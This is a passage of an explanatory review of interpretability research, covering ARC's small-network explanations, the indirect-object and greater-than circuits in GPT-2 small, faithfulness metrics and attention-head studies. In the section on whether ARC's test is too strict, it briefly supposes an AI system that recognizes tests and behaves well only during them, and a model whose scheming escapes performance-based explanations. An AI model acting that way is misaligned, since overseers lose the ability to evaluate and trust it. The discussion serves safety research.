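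The surprise totals 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1, which accounts for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges added 4, and the two near-matches added 11 each. The calculation is almost exact, so hardly any surprise remains beyond these 40 bits. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly equals the optimization in the network, because training probably had to tune the two near-matches. It didn't measure that optimization independently, so the claim of full understanding is a reasonable judgement rather than a proof.

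### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for the smallest networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons, finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less certain that it fully understands this network. ARC again built a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

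The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for meaningful features in it and found them in five neurons. The table shows approximately what each of these five neurons holds, with the values after the network has read 3, 9, 4 and 7.

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all are negative) | 9 |
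| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2, if it does | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number just before the latest | 2 |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two before the latest | 0 |

Neurons 6 and 1 are useful because ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the example, ignoring the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, which is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16.

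ARC gives three reasons for being stuck. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so they can't be studied in small isolated groups as these five were. Most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade network. And the descriptions of the five neurons are approximations with errors that ARC has not accounted for, and these errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. As a result, ARC can't yet turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

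Two people made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance in those neurons, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. The commenter had not looked at ten of the other neurons and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

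The other, Keane, found that the network is always right when every number except the largest two is set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any neuron hurts accuracy badly. In Keane's account, the hidden values follow a spiral as the network reads, and the output matrix converts the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. When asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights, Keane produced a linear summary of the network for each pair of positions the top two numbers can occupy, but wasn't sure that this answered the request. The summary also leaves out the other eight numbers, which seem to cause the errors. Neither commenter claimed to have solved the network.

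This 432-parameter network is more than 500 times smaller than the modular addition transformer, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine where explanations stop. Part of the difference is that ARC's test is stricter. Another part is that modular addition has a symmetry that lets one formula cover every input. The smaller network is also wrong almost 5% of the time, which probably makes it harder to account for, because an explanation of the ideal method won't predict its mistakes.

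ARC has since turned to networks with random weights, hoping to later adapt its methods to each step of training. In 2026 it launched a public contest to estimate the average output of such networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and said that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models". The second phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. It closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Accurate estimates for these networks wouldn't explain a trained one, because random weights contain none of the structure that training creates.

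### Whether the test is too strict

One might object that safety doesn't require complete explanations. Anyone can measure how often a network gets the second-largest number right by running it and counting. To find out whether a model is deceptive, it may be enough to understand the few parts involved, and a precise account of a network's ordinary mistakes seems irrelevant.

ARC argues that sampling fails for the events that matter most. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. A highly intelligent system might also recognize a test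 and behave well during it, which would make sampling misleading no matter how many runs were done. ARC expects a method that at least matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

ARC chose estimates over proofs because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts of a network, including interactions that have no real effect. ARC thinks this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that parts are unrelated, and can be revised when someone points out a connection.

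These are good reasons to want such estimates, but they support a goal other than human understanding. ARC says its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use them. Its test is therefore stricter than most about accuracy and more lenient about readability. Even so, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* tentatively suggests that whatever blocks ARC's plans is likely to block mechanistic interpretability too.

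It's also unclear whether passing the test would reveal the dangers that motivate it. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming may contribute nothing to a model's measured performance. The best explanation of that performance could then leave out the scheming, and the commenter doesn't see how to include it without also explaining everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

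## Circuits found for single tasks

GPT-2 small is far too large for the exhaustive checks that work on networks with a few dozen parameters, so researchers have usually explained one behaviour at a time. They write prompts that isolate the behaviour, then search for the attention heads and MLPs responsible. The best-known result is a circuit that chooses between two names.

### Choosing Mary over John

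In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so most of the rest must have gone to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower success rate of 79.7%, perhaps because it used different prompts or a stricter rule for scoring answers.

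A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. In the example, it happens in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads have already marked "went" as the word after "John", so the induction heads attend to "went".
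2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. What they write changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find to the output. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The table lists all seven classes. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

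| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Link the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
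| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | Layer 9: heads 0 and 7; layer 10: heads 1, 2, 6 and 10; layer 11: heads 2 and 9 | Take over if the name-movers are missing |

The negative name-movers lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

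The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. To separate them, the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the signal points to John's place in the sentence and −1 if it points to Mary's. "Name" is 1 for John, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals pointed to Mary, the model scored "John" 3.16 higher than "Mary", almost as large a gap as "Mary" had over "John" before. The position signal is probably the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding words at the start of the prompt made no difference. The team could not fully work out how the model encodes either signal.

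### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Ordinary ablation of a head also changes every later component that reads from it, so they developed path patching, which changes only what a head sends along a chosen route.

Suppose they want to know whether head 8.6 affects where name-mover 9.9 attends. They need a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They then run the model four times:

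1. Run it on the second prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give 8.6 its output from the second prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Save the query that 9.9 would now compute.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, changing only that query, and measure the logit difference.

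A large fall would mean that head 8.6 helps the model predict "Mary" through its effect on the query of head 9.9. The third run recomputes the MLPs, so the path from 8.6 to 9.9 can pass through them but not through another head.

The team first patched the direct route from each head to the output. Three heads pushed the output strongly toward the right name, and two pushed it away. The team then patched the routes into the queries of the first three heads, found the S-inhibition heads, and kept working backward from there.

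The researchers also tested what each group of heads does. For the name-movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They say they ran out of time to check the duplicate-token and induction heads as thoroughly.

### Faithful but incomplete

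To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues left each of the 26 heads running at the token positions where it has a role. They replaced all other head outputs with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of the original difference. This percentage is the paper's faithfulness score, and it can't be compared with a fraction of loss recovered on ordinary text.

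A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the task, either one would score well alone. The team noticed this problem when they removed all three name-movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. (The cause of such self-repair is still unclear.)

They therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the two:

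incompleteness = | circuit without the set − model without the set |

Each term is an average logit difference. The gap was small when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the worst sets, it found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them. The circuit describes the intact model fairly well but does not reliably predict what happens when heads are removed.

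The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Every head passed because removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting, usually after the team had removed related heads.

A simpler circuit illustrates how little faithfulness alone establishes. It has only 13 heads and omits the backup and negative name-movers, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. It did worse than the 26-head circuit when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, and about as badly when they searched for the worst sets to remove.

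The account also omits the MLPs, which ran normally throughout these tests. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all eleven of those left the model unable to do the task. The team doesn't know what they contribute, and it can't explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the effect of layer normalization.

Another experiment shows that the three-step algorithm can't be quite right. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then appear twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves neither. The model did worse, as they had predicted from the circuit, preferring the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% on control prompts in which the extra sentence repeated John. But it was still right about 77% of the time. In these prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attend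 to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. A looser version of the algorithm, in which repetition lowers a name's score without eliminating it, might fit this result, but they did not test one.

### Later years

The indirect-object circuit leaves out the MLPs, but a second well-known circuit depends on them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The total probability of the valid endings was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the invalid ones.

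Path patching identified seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the prompt. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of all later years, while MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50, which would favour wars of a plausible length. MLP 8 acts mainly through the other three MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving the rest of the model the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701, which pushes the other components towards wrong answers. The difference was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they instead gave only the circuit the altered year, the difference fell to −36.6 points, meaning the model favoured invalid years.

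Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 can be replaced one at a time with almost no effect. No single neuron can compare the years, because a neuron only scales a fixed list of scores up or down, and the cutoff has to move when the start year changes. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison.

It remains unclear how the neurons get the right cutoff. Hanna and colleagues found the start years arranged in order in the model's activations, which looks like a natural basis for comparing them. But removing the directions that contain this order hardly changed performance. A more thorough removal of information about the year from the heads' outputs still left a difference of 64.7 points. The MLPs might contain something like a lookup table of later years. The team concludes that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic. (Researchers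 have since used transcoders to look more closely at these MLPs.)

The circuit also works outside the original template. It recovers 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a similar sentence about a range of prices. It recovers only 67.8% on a list of rising years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%.

Sometimes the model uses the circuit when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it predicts years after 1732. It also fails to use the circuit when it would help. After "1732 is smaller than 17", it predicts "32" again and relies on a different set of heads and MLPs. The "greater-than circuit" is therefore narrower than the concept of greater than.

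The third standard task for this kind of analysis is choosing a gendered pronoun. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses it alongside the other two and cites a 2023 circuit by Mathwin and others. The paper identifies directions within the model's components that push the output towards "he" or "she", and shows that rescaling these directions can change the prediction.

### The score depends on the test

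The 87% for the indirect-object circuit comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to replace the ablated values with averages or with values from another prompt. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

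They then retested the indirect-object circuit in several ways:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.
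- Taking replacement values from single prompts, instead of averages, lowered the score.
- Ablating the other heads at every token position, and not just some, also lowered it.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary…") than on those that mention it second.

The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data too.

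Scores also varied widely between prompts. Some reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Circuits in other models have similar problems. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that a circuit in Pythia-70m, another small language model, had a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's.

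Some of these choices change what the test measures. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar prompts removes information about which name is which, but keeps anything the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The indirect-object circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Replacing outputs with zeros would include that mechanism in the test, and would probably produce a larger circuit.

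Causal scrubbing would be stricter because it tests each route from input to output separately. But Miller and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

### Automated searches

Finding circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Miller and colleagues examined three methods. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time to see which matter. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible while keeping the output similar. Head Importance Scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients, which is faster but less exact.

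These methods were also tested on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in its transformer carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary. It seems essential when its values are set to zero, because that removes the position information.

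An earlier evaluation searched for circuits by swapping values but scored the results against the circuits that are correct when values are set to zero, so all three methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for searching and scoring, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a single best circuit unless researchers also specify the ablation and the metric.

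Success on two compiled programs is weak evidence of how well these methods work on GPT-2 small, where nobody has a correct answer to compare against. The methods also return only a circuit's parts and the connections between them, so someone still has to work out what each part does.

### Same answer, different circuit

A circuit in GPT-2 small may also be specific to that model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five other models of the same architecture. Those five share a training recipe and differ from each other only in their random starting point. All six models choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

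The team used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". They ran one prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs from the other prompt. If the model switched to the other prompt's answer, those heads were enough to carry it. Switching the answer in more than 90% of cases took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. GPT-2 small was trained on different data, which could explain the extra head. But at a 95% threshold, the five models also differed among themselves, some needing two heads and others three. In one of them, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed.

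The three heads found by He and colleagues are compatible with the 26 found by Wang and colleagues, because the smaller count includes only the heads needed at the last token. Most of the detection of the repeated name has already happened by that point.

Their main contribution is a theory of how much evidence such claims require. For a claim that a set of heads is sufficient, the minimum is

expected number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / D

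where α is the accepted chance of certifying a false claim. D is the average evidence that each intervention gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim.

If a set of heads switches the answer 92% of the time, showing that the true rate is above 90% takes at least about 1,300 interventions at a 5% significance level. If the true rate is 91%, it takes about 5,200, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. The team's own procedure needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

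With fewer prompts, it is easy to accept a false claim. When He and colleagues tried every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and checked whether any passed the threshold, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. Ruling out every smaller set is harder still. They did this for GPT-2 small by testing each head and each of the 10,296 pairs of heads.

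These results make claims about circuits more precise, but the claims are modest. A certificate that three heads are enough to switch the answer doesn't show what those heads compute.

### What distillation preserves

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model initialised from every other layer of GPT-2 small and then trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 almost completely lost the ability to identify indirect objects. It chose the right name 35.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2 small on the same prompts, and no head took over the role of the name-movers. Since 35.2% is worse than guessing, DistilGPT-2 may simply favour names that appear more often, though the paper doesn't test this.

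The smaller model mostly kept the ability to choose later years, giving them a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2 small. A head in layer 4 attended to the prompt much as head 9.1 does in GPT-2 small, with an average correlation of 0.945. Similar attention does not prove that the two heads do the same thing, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't verified the rest of the circuit.

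They suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into fewer layers. Depth alone is not a convincing explanation, because the longest chain of heads in the indirect-object circuit has only four steps, which would fit into six layers. The comparison also covers only two circuits and one pair of models, and their list of indirect-object heads differs from the original in four places.

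The result is more useful as a warning that average loss can hide changes in individual abilities. DistilGPT-2's loss on a standard sample of Wikipedia text is about 0.4 higher than GPT-2 small's, and nobody could tell from that difference that one of these abilities had disappeared while the other had largely survived.

### Why the circuits don't add up to the model

The two main circuits include 31 different heads, about a fifth of the model's total, and four of its twelve MLPs. These components have not been fully explained. The four MLPs contain almost 19 million parameters, but Hanna and colleagues describe what they do for only one type of sentence. Wang and colleagues tested the heads in their circuit on sentences about two people, one of whom is usually giving something to the other.

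Some components also belong to both circuits. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 help detect the repeated name in one and carry the start year in the other. Induction may explain both roles, since an induction head at the second "17" would attend to the "32" that followed the first "17". But studying either circuit alone would not have shown this, and the heads may have other roles that appear in neither. Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the name-movers contain several overlapping functions. They split each head's weight matrices into independent directions and found that only a few mattered for the indirect-object task. They could not interpret all of the directions they found.

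Explaining more tasks would help, but no one has a list of all the tasks that GPT-2 small performs, and it isn't obvious how to count them. Finishing a sentence about a war and continuing a list of rising years use mostly the same components, plus a few extra for the list, so they could count as one task or two. A complete account would also have to cover when each circuit becomes active and what happens when several are active at once. The sentence that gives the end of a war before its start shows that these can't be assumed.

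The faithfulness scores of both circuits come from templated prompts, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the model's behavior on ordinary text the known circuits explain. Estimating that would require running the model on ordinary text with only those circuits active, and nobody has yet specified the rules for when to switch each circuit on or off.

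## The 144 attention heads

The two circuits in the previous section involve 31 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, but only on a few types of sentence. A complete explanation would have to cover what every head does on any text. Researchers have come fairly close to explaining one head this fully. They know much less about the other 143, although they have looked at all of them.

### Induction heads

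Induction heads, such as the one that completes "Dursley", attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raise the model's probability of predicting it next. This works for any pair of tokens, even a meaningless one, so researchers can find induction heads by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how much each head attends, on average, to the token that followed the earlier copy. This average is called the head's induction score.

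*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found a difference between two of GPT-2 small's several induction heads, which can look redundant. Head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) scores about 0.7 even when only one token matches. Head 5.1 scores below 0.3 in that case but above 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row match. When the researchers changed the first of two matching tokens in real text, the score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

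This kind of result is hard to fit into the simple rule, and people disagree about how much the rule explains. In the 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Shlegeris estimated 10–20% without naming a model, and one participant warned that the answer might depend heavily on which model they meant.

Redwood's published figure of 35% doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from the two-layer model described earlier, not from GPT-2 small. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also scores only the predictions that follow tokens after which induction often helps. Scoring every token gives a lower percentage, which might account for the 10–20%, but the write-up doesn't include the lower figure.

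The team also tested each part of the strict account separately:

| Claim about the induction heads | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| What they copy depends only on the token they attend to | 90% |
| What they search for depends only on the current token | 51% |
| What they match it against comes only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| All three together | 35% |

The account of copying is nearly right, so most of the error is in the account of how the heads choose where to attend. The heads match several tokens and also rely on a previous-token head that does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

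Nanda's position in the dialogue fits these numbers. He said the original analysis had found induction as one term in a head's computation, without showing that the head does nothing else. He also expected many variants, such as heads that choose between two earlier continuations of the same token.

Some variants don't match tokens at all. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. One head in that model performs induction on rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in a poem, which makes another line break more likely. The head matches the vowel sound, then copies what followed the earlier match, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". The team found that early induction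 heads in this model often copy literally and that later ones match more loosely. These results may not hold in GPT-2 small, but they show how broadly researchers now use the word "induction".

### Copy suppression

The best-explained head in GPT-2 small is 10.7, which appears in the indirect-object circuit as a negative name-mover. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that it has one main role on all kinds of text, which is to stop the model from repeating a word merely because the word has already appeared. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

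1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it is already in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. The team also gave the head a query representing a prediction of a single token and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. The best match was the predicted token 95.7% of the time. Because GPT-2 small's embedding and unembedding are the same, the head might have been matching identical tokens. The team checked this by building the query from the token as an input instead of as a prediction, and the match was much weaker.

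McDougall and colleagues then examined the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improves most, which account for half of its total benefit. About 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. In one example, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely and "passwords" more likely.

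To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From what the head wrote about each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

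effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left / divergence with the head's output replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. Both figures cover only what the head writes directly to the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss.

The test is lenient, however, because it keeps the head's actual attention to every token that passes the filter, so it doesn't test an explanation of how strongly the head attends. It also recovers more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although 10.7 scores highest. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's benefit to average loss, but only 45% of the size of the change in loss at each token. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and these effects cancel out in the average.

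A stricter version recalculates the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicts each earlier token. It recovers 25%, even though it doesn't change what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues raised this to 61% by letting the head respond to related forms of a word, such as "prison" and "prisons", and by fitting two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary. That adds about 100,000 numbers, half as many as the head has weights, so the explanation is hardly compact. Neither figure matches the 30–40% that Nanda quoted in the dialogue.

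The remaining 39% may reflect the same role. The 61% version differed clearly from the model in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head was attending mostly to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues think many of these are cases of copy suppression that their formula misses, but they can't yet say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

They also don't know why training produced it. One theory is that it corrects overconfidence, since removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another is that it counteracts a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output. That can't be the whole reason, because weaker versions of the behaviour appear in models with separate input and output matrices.

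### One look at every head

McDougall and colleagues studied one head in depth. Kissane and colleagues took the opposite approach and examined all 144 briefly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, which rewrites the combined output of its twelve heads as a sum of a few features. The heads' outputs sit side by side in the vector, so each feature's direction can be cut into twelve pieces, one per head. The size of each piece shows roughly how much of the feature comes from that head:

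share of head k = length of piece k / total length of the twelve pieces

For every head, Robert Krzyzanowski looked at the ten features with the largest shares. He examined the texts that activated each feature most, the earlier tokens that contributed to it, and the next tokens it made more likely, then looked for a common theme.

In layers 0 to 3, most features concern single tokens or common pairs of tokens. The middle layers contain more abstract themes, such as phrases that give reasons. Layer 11 returns mainly to grammar and common pairs. Some of the labels are:

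| Head | Suggested role |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Responds to variants of "of" |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token |
| 8.1 | Copies prepositions that appeared earlier |
| 8.5 | Continues constructions such as "either A or B" |
| 9.1 | Continues numbers, dates and other sequences |
| 10.6 | Handles official titles |
| 11.3 | Tracks long-range context, possibly to adjust confidence |

Head 9.1 is a successor head, which predicts the next item in an ordered series. For instance, when a list has reached 16, the head makes "17" more likely. The same head is part of the greater-than circuit, where it helps favour later years. Both tasks could involve moving forward along a sequence, although neither study tests this.

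Krzyzanowski found only 14 heads whose ten features all seemed closely related. Another 8 had one or two exceptions, 4 had exactly two themes, and the other 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several roles, but this includes the 8 heads with one or two exceptions. If those 8 have one role each, the share falls to about 85%.

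A test that did not use features confirmed one case, head 10.2, which had seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. On artificial texts for each task, removing 10.2 did more damage than removing any other head in its layer.

The team describes the method as "a rough heuristic". Ten features is a small sample, and the most prominent role can hide others, so a head with ten similar features may still do something else. The team therefore treats its estimate as a minimum. But the estimate could also be too high, as the team acknowledges elsewhere. The autoencoder may have learned misleading features, or a person may miss a theme that connects ten apparently unrelated ones. Head 5.10, for example, makes words more likely when they suit the topic of the text. Krzyzanowski classed it as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but "responds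 to topic" could also count as a single role.

HeadVis shows the same difficulty in Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words, and it also links each line break to the previous one. Its internal values form three separate clusters, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it has three roles. Another head, which an earlier study had connected with multiple-choice questions, seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, in both quizzes and dialogues. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single role, but they have no description precise enough to test. The number of polysemantic heads therefore depends partly on how broadly researchers define a role.

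### What a list of heads leaves out

Even an accurate label for every head would miss some of what attention does, because several heads can produce one feature together. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Several heads each contribute more than 10% of this feature. In GPT-2 small, they chose to inspect features that come mostly from one head, so they would tend to miss cases like this.

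Looking at features also corrected an earlier account of how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. The position signal had seemed to be the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues found that it mainly records whether the first "John" came before or after "and". When they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 with those from prompts with other names and different distances, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

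Another obstacle is self-repair, which kept the indirect-object circuit working without its name-movers. Copy suppression explains part of it, because the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress once the name-movers no longer predict "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads, which are harder to explain. Removing the direct prediction of "Mary" from the signal they receive makes little difference to most of them, so they must respond mainly to something else.

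Self-repair also occurs in other models and on other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backups. An ablation can therefore make an important head look unimportant.

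A head's label also gives little information about what the head does when its role doesn't apply. The attention weights have to sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. In Redwood's two-layer model, the induction heads often attend to the first token of the text when the current token hasn't appeared before. If a head writes very little from that position, it is effectively idle. Researchers usually set such cases aside. When Kissane and colleagues checked how often heads 5.1 and 5.5 perform induction on ordinary text, they excluded cases where the heads attended only to the first token. That makes sense for identifying a role, but to explain the model completely, researchers would need to predict when each head is idle and confirm that what it writes then doesn't matter.

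The cause of the attention pattern is usually the largest gap in the explanation of a head. Kissane and colleagues describe what heads write and which tokens they take it from, but mostly leave open why the heads attend to those tokens. The cause is unclear even for head 10.7. Where this head is most useful, its average attention to the tokens it mainly attends to is 0.21. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's information about those tokens to the tokens' identity, its attention to them typically fell by 0.09. Its attention also fell in many cases when they kept only the predicted word in the query, so something else in the query matters, but they don't know what it represents.

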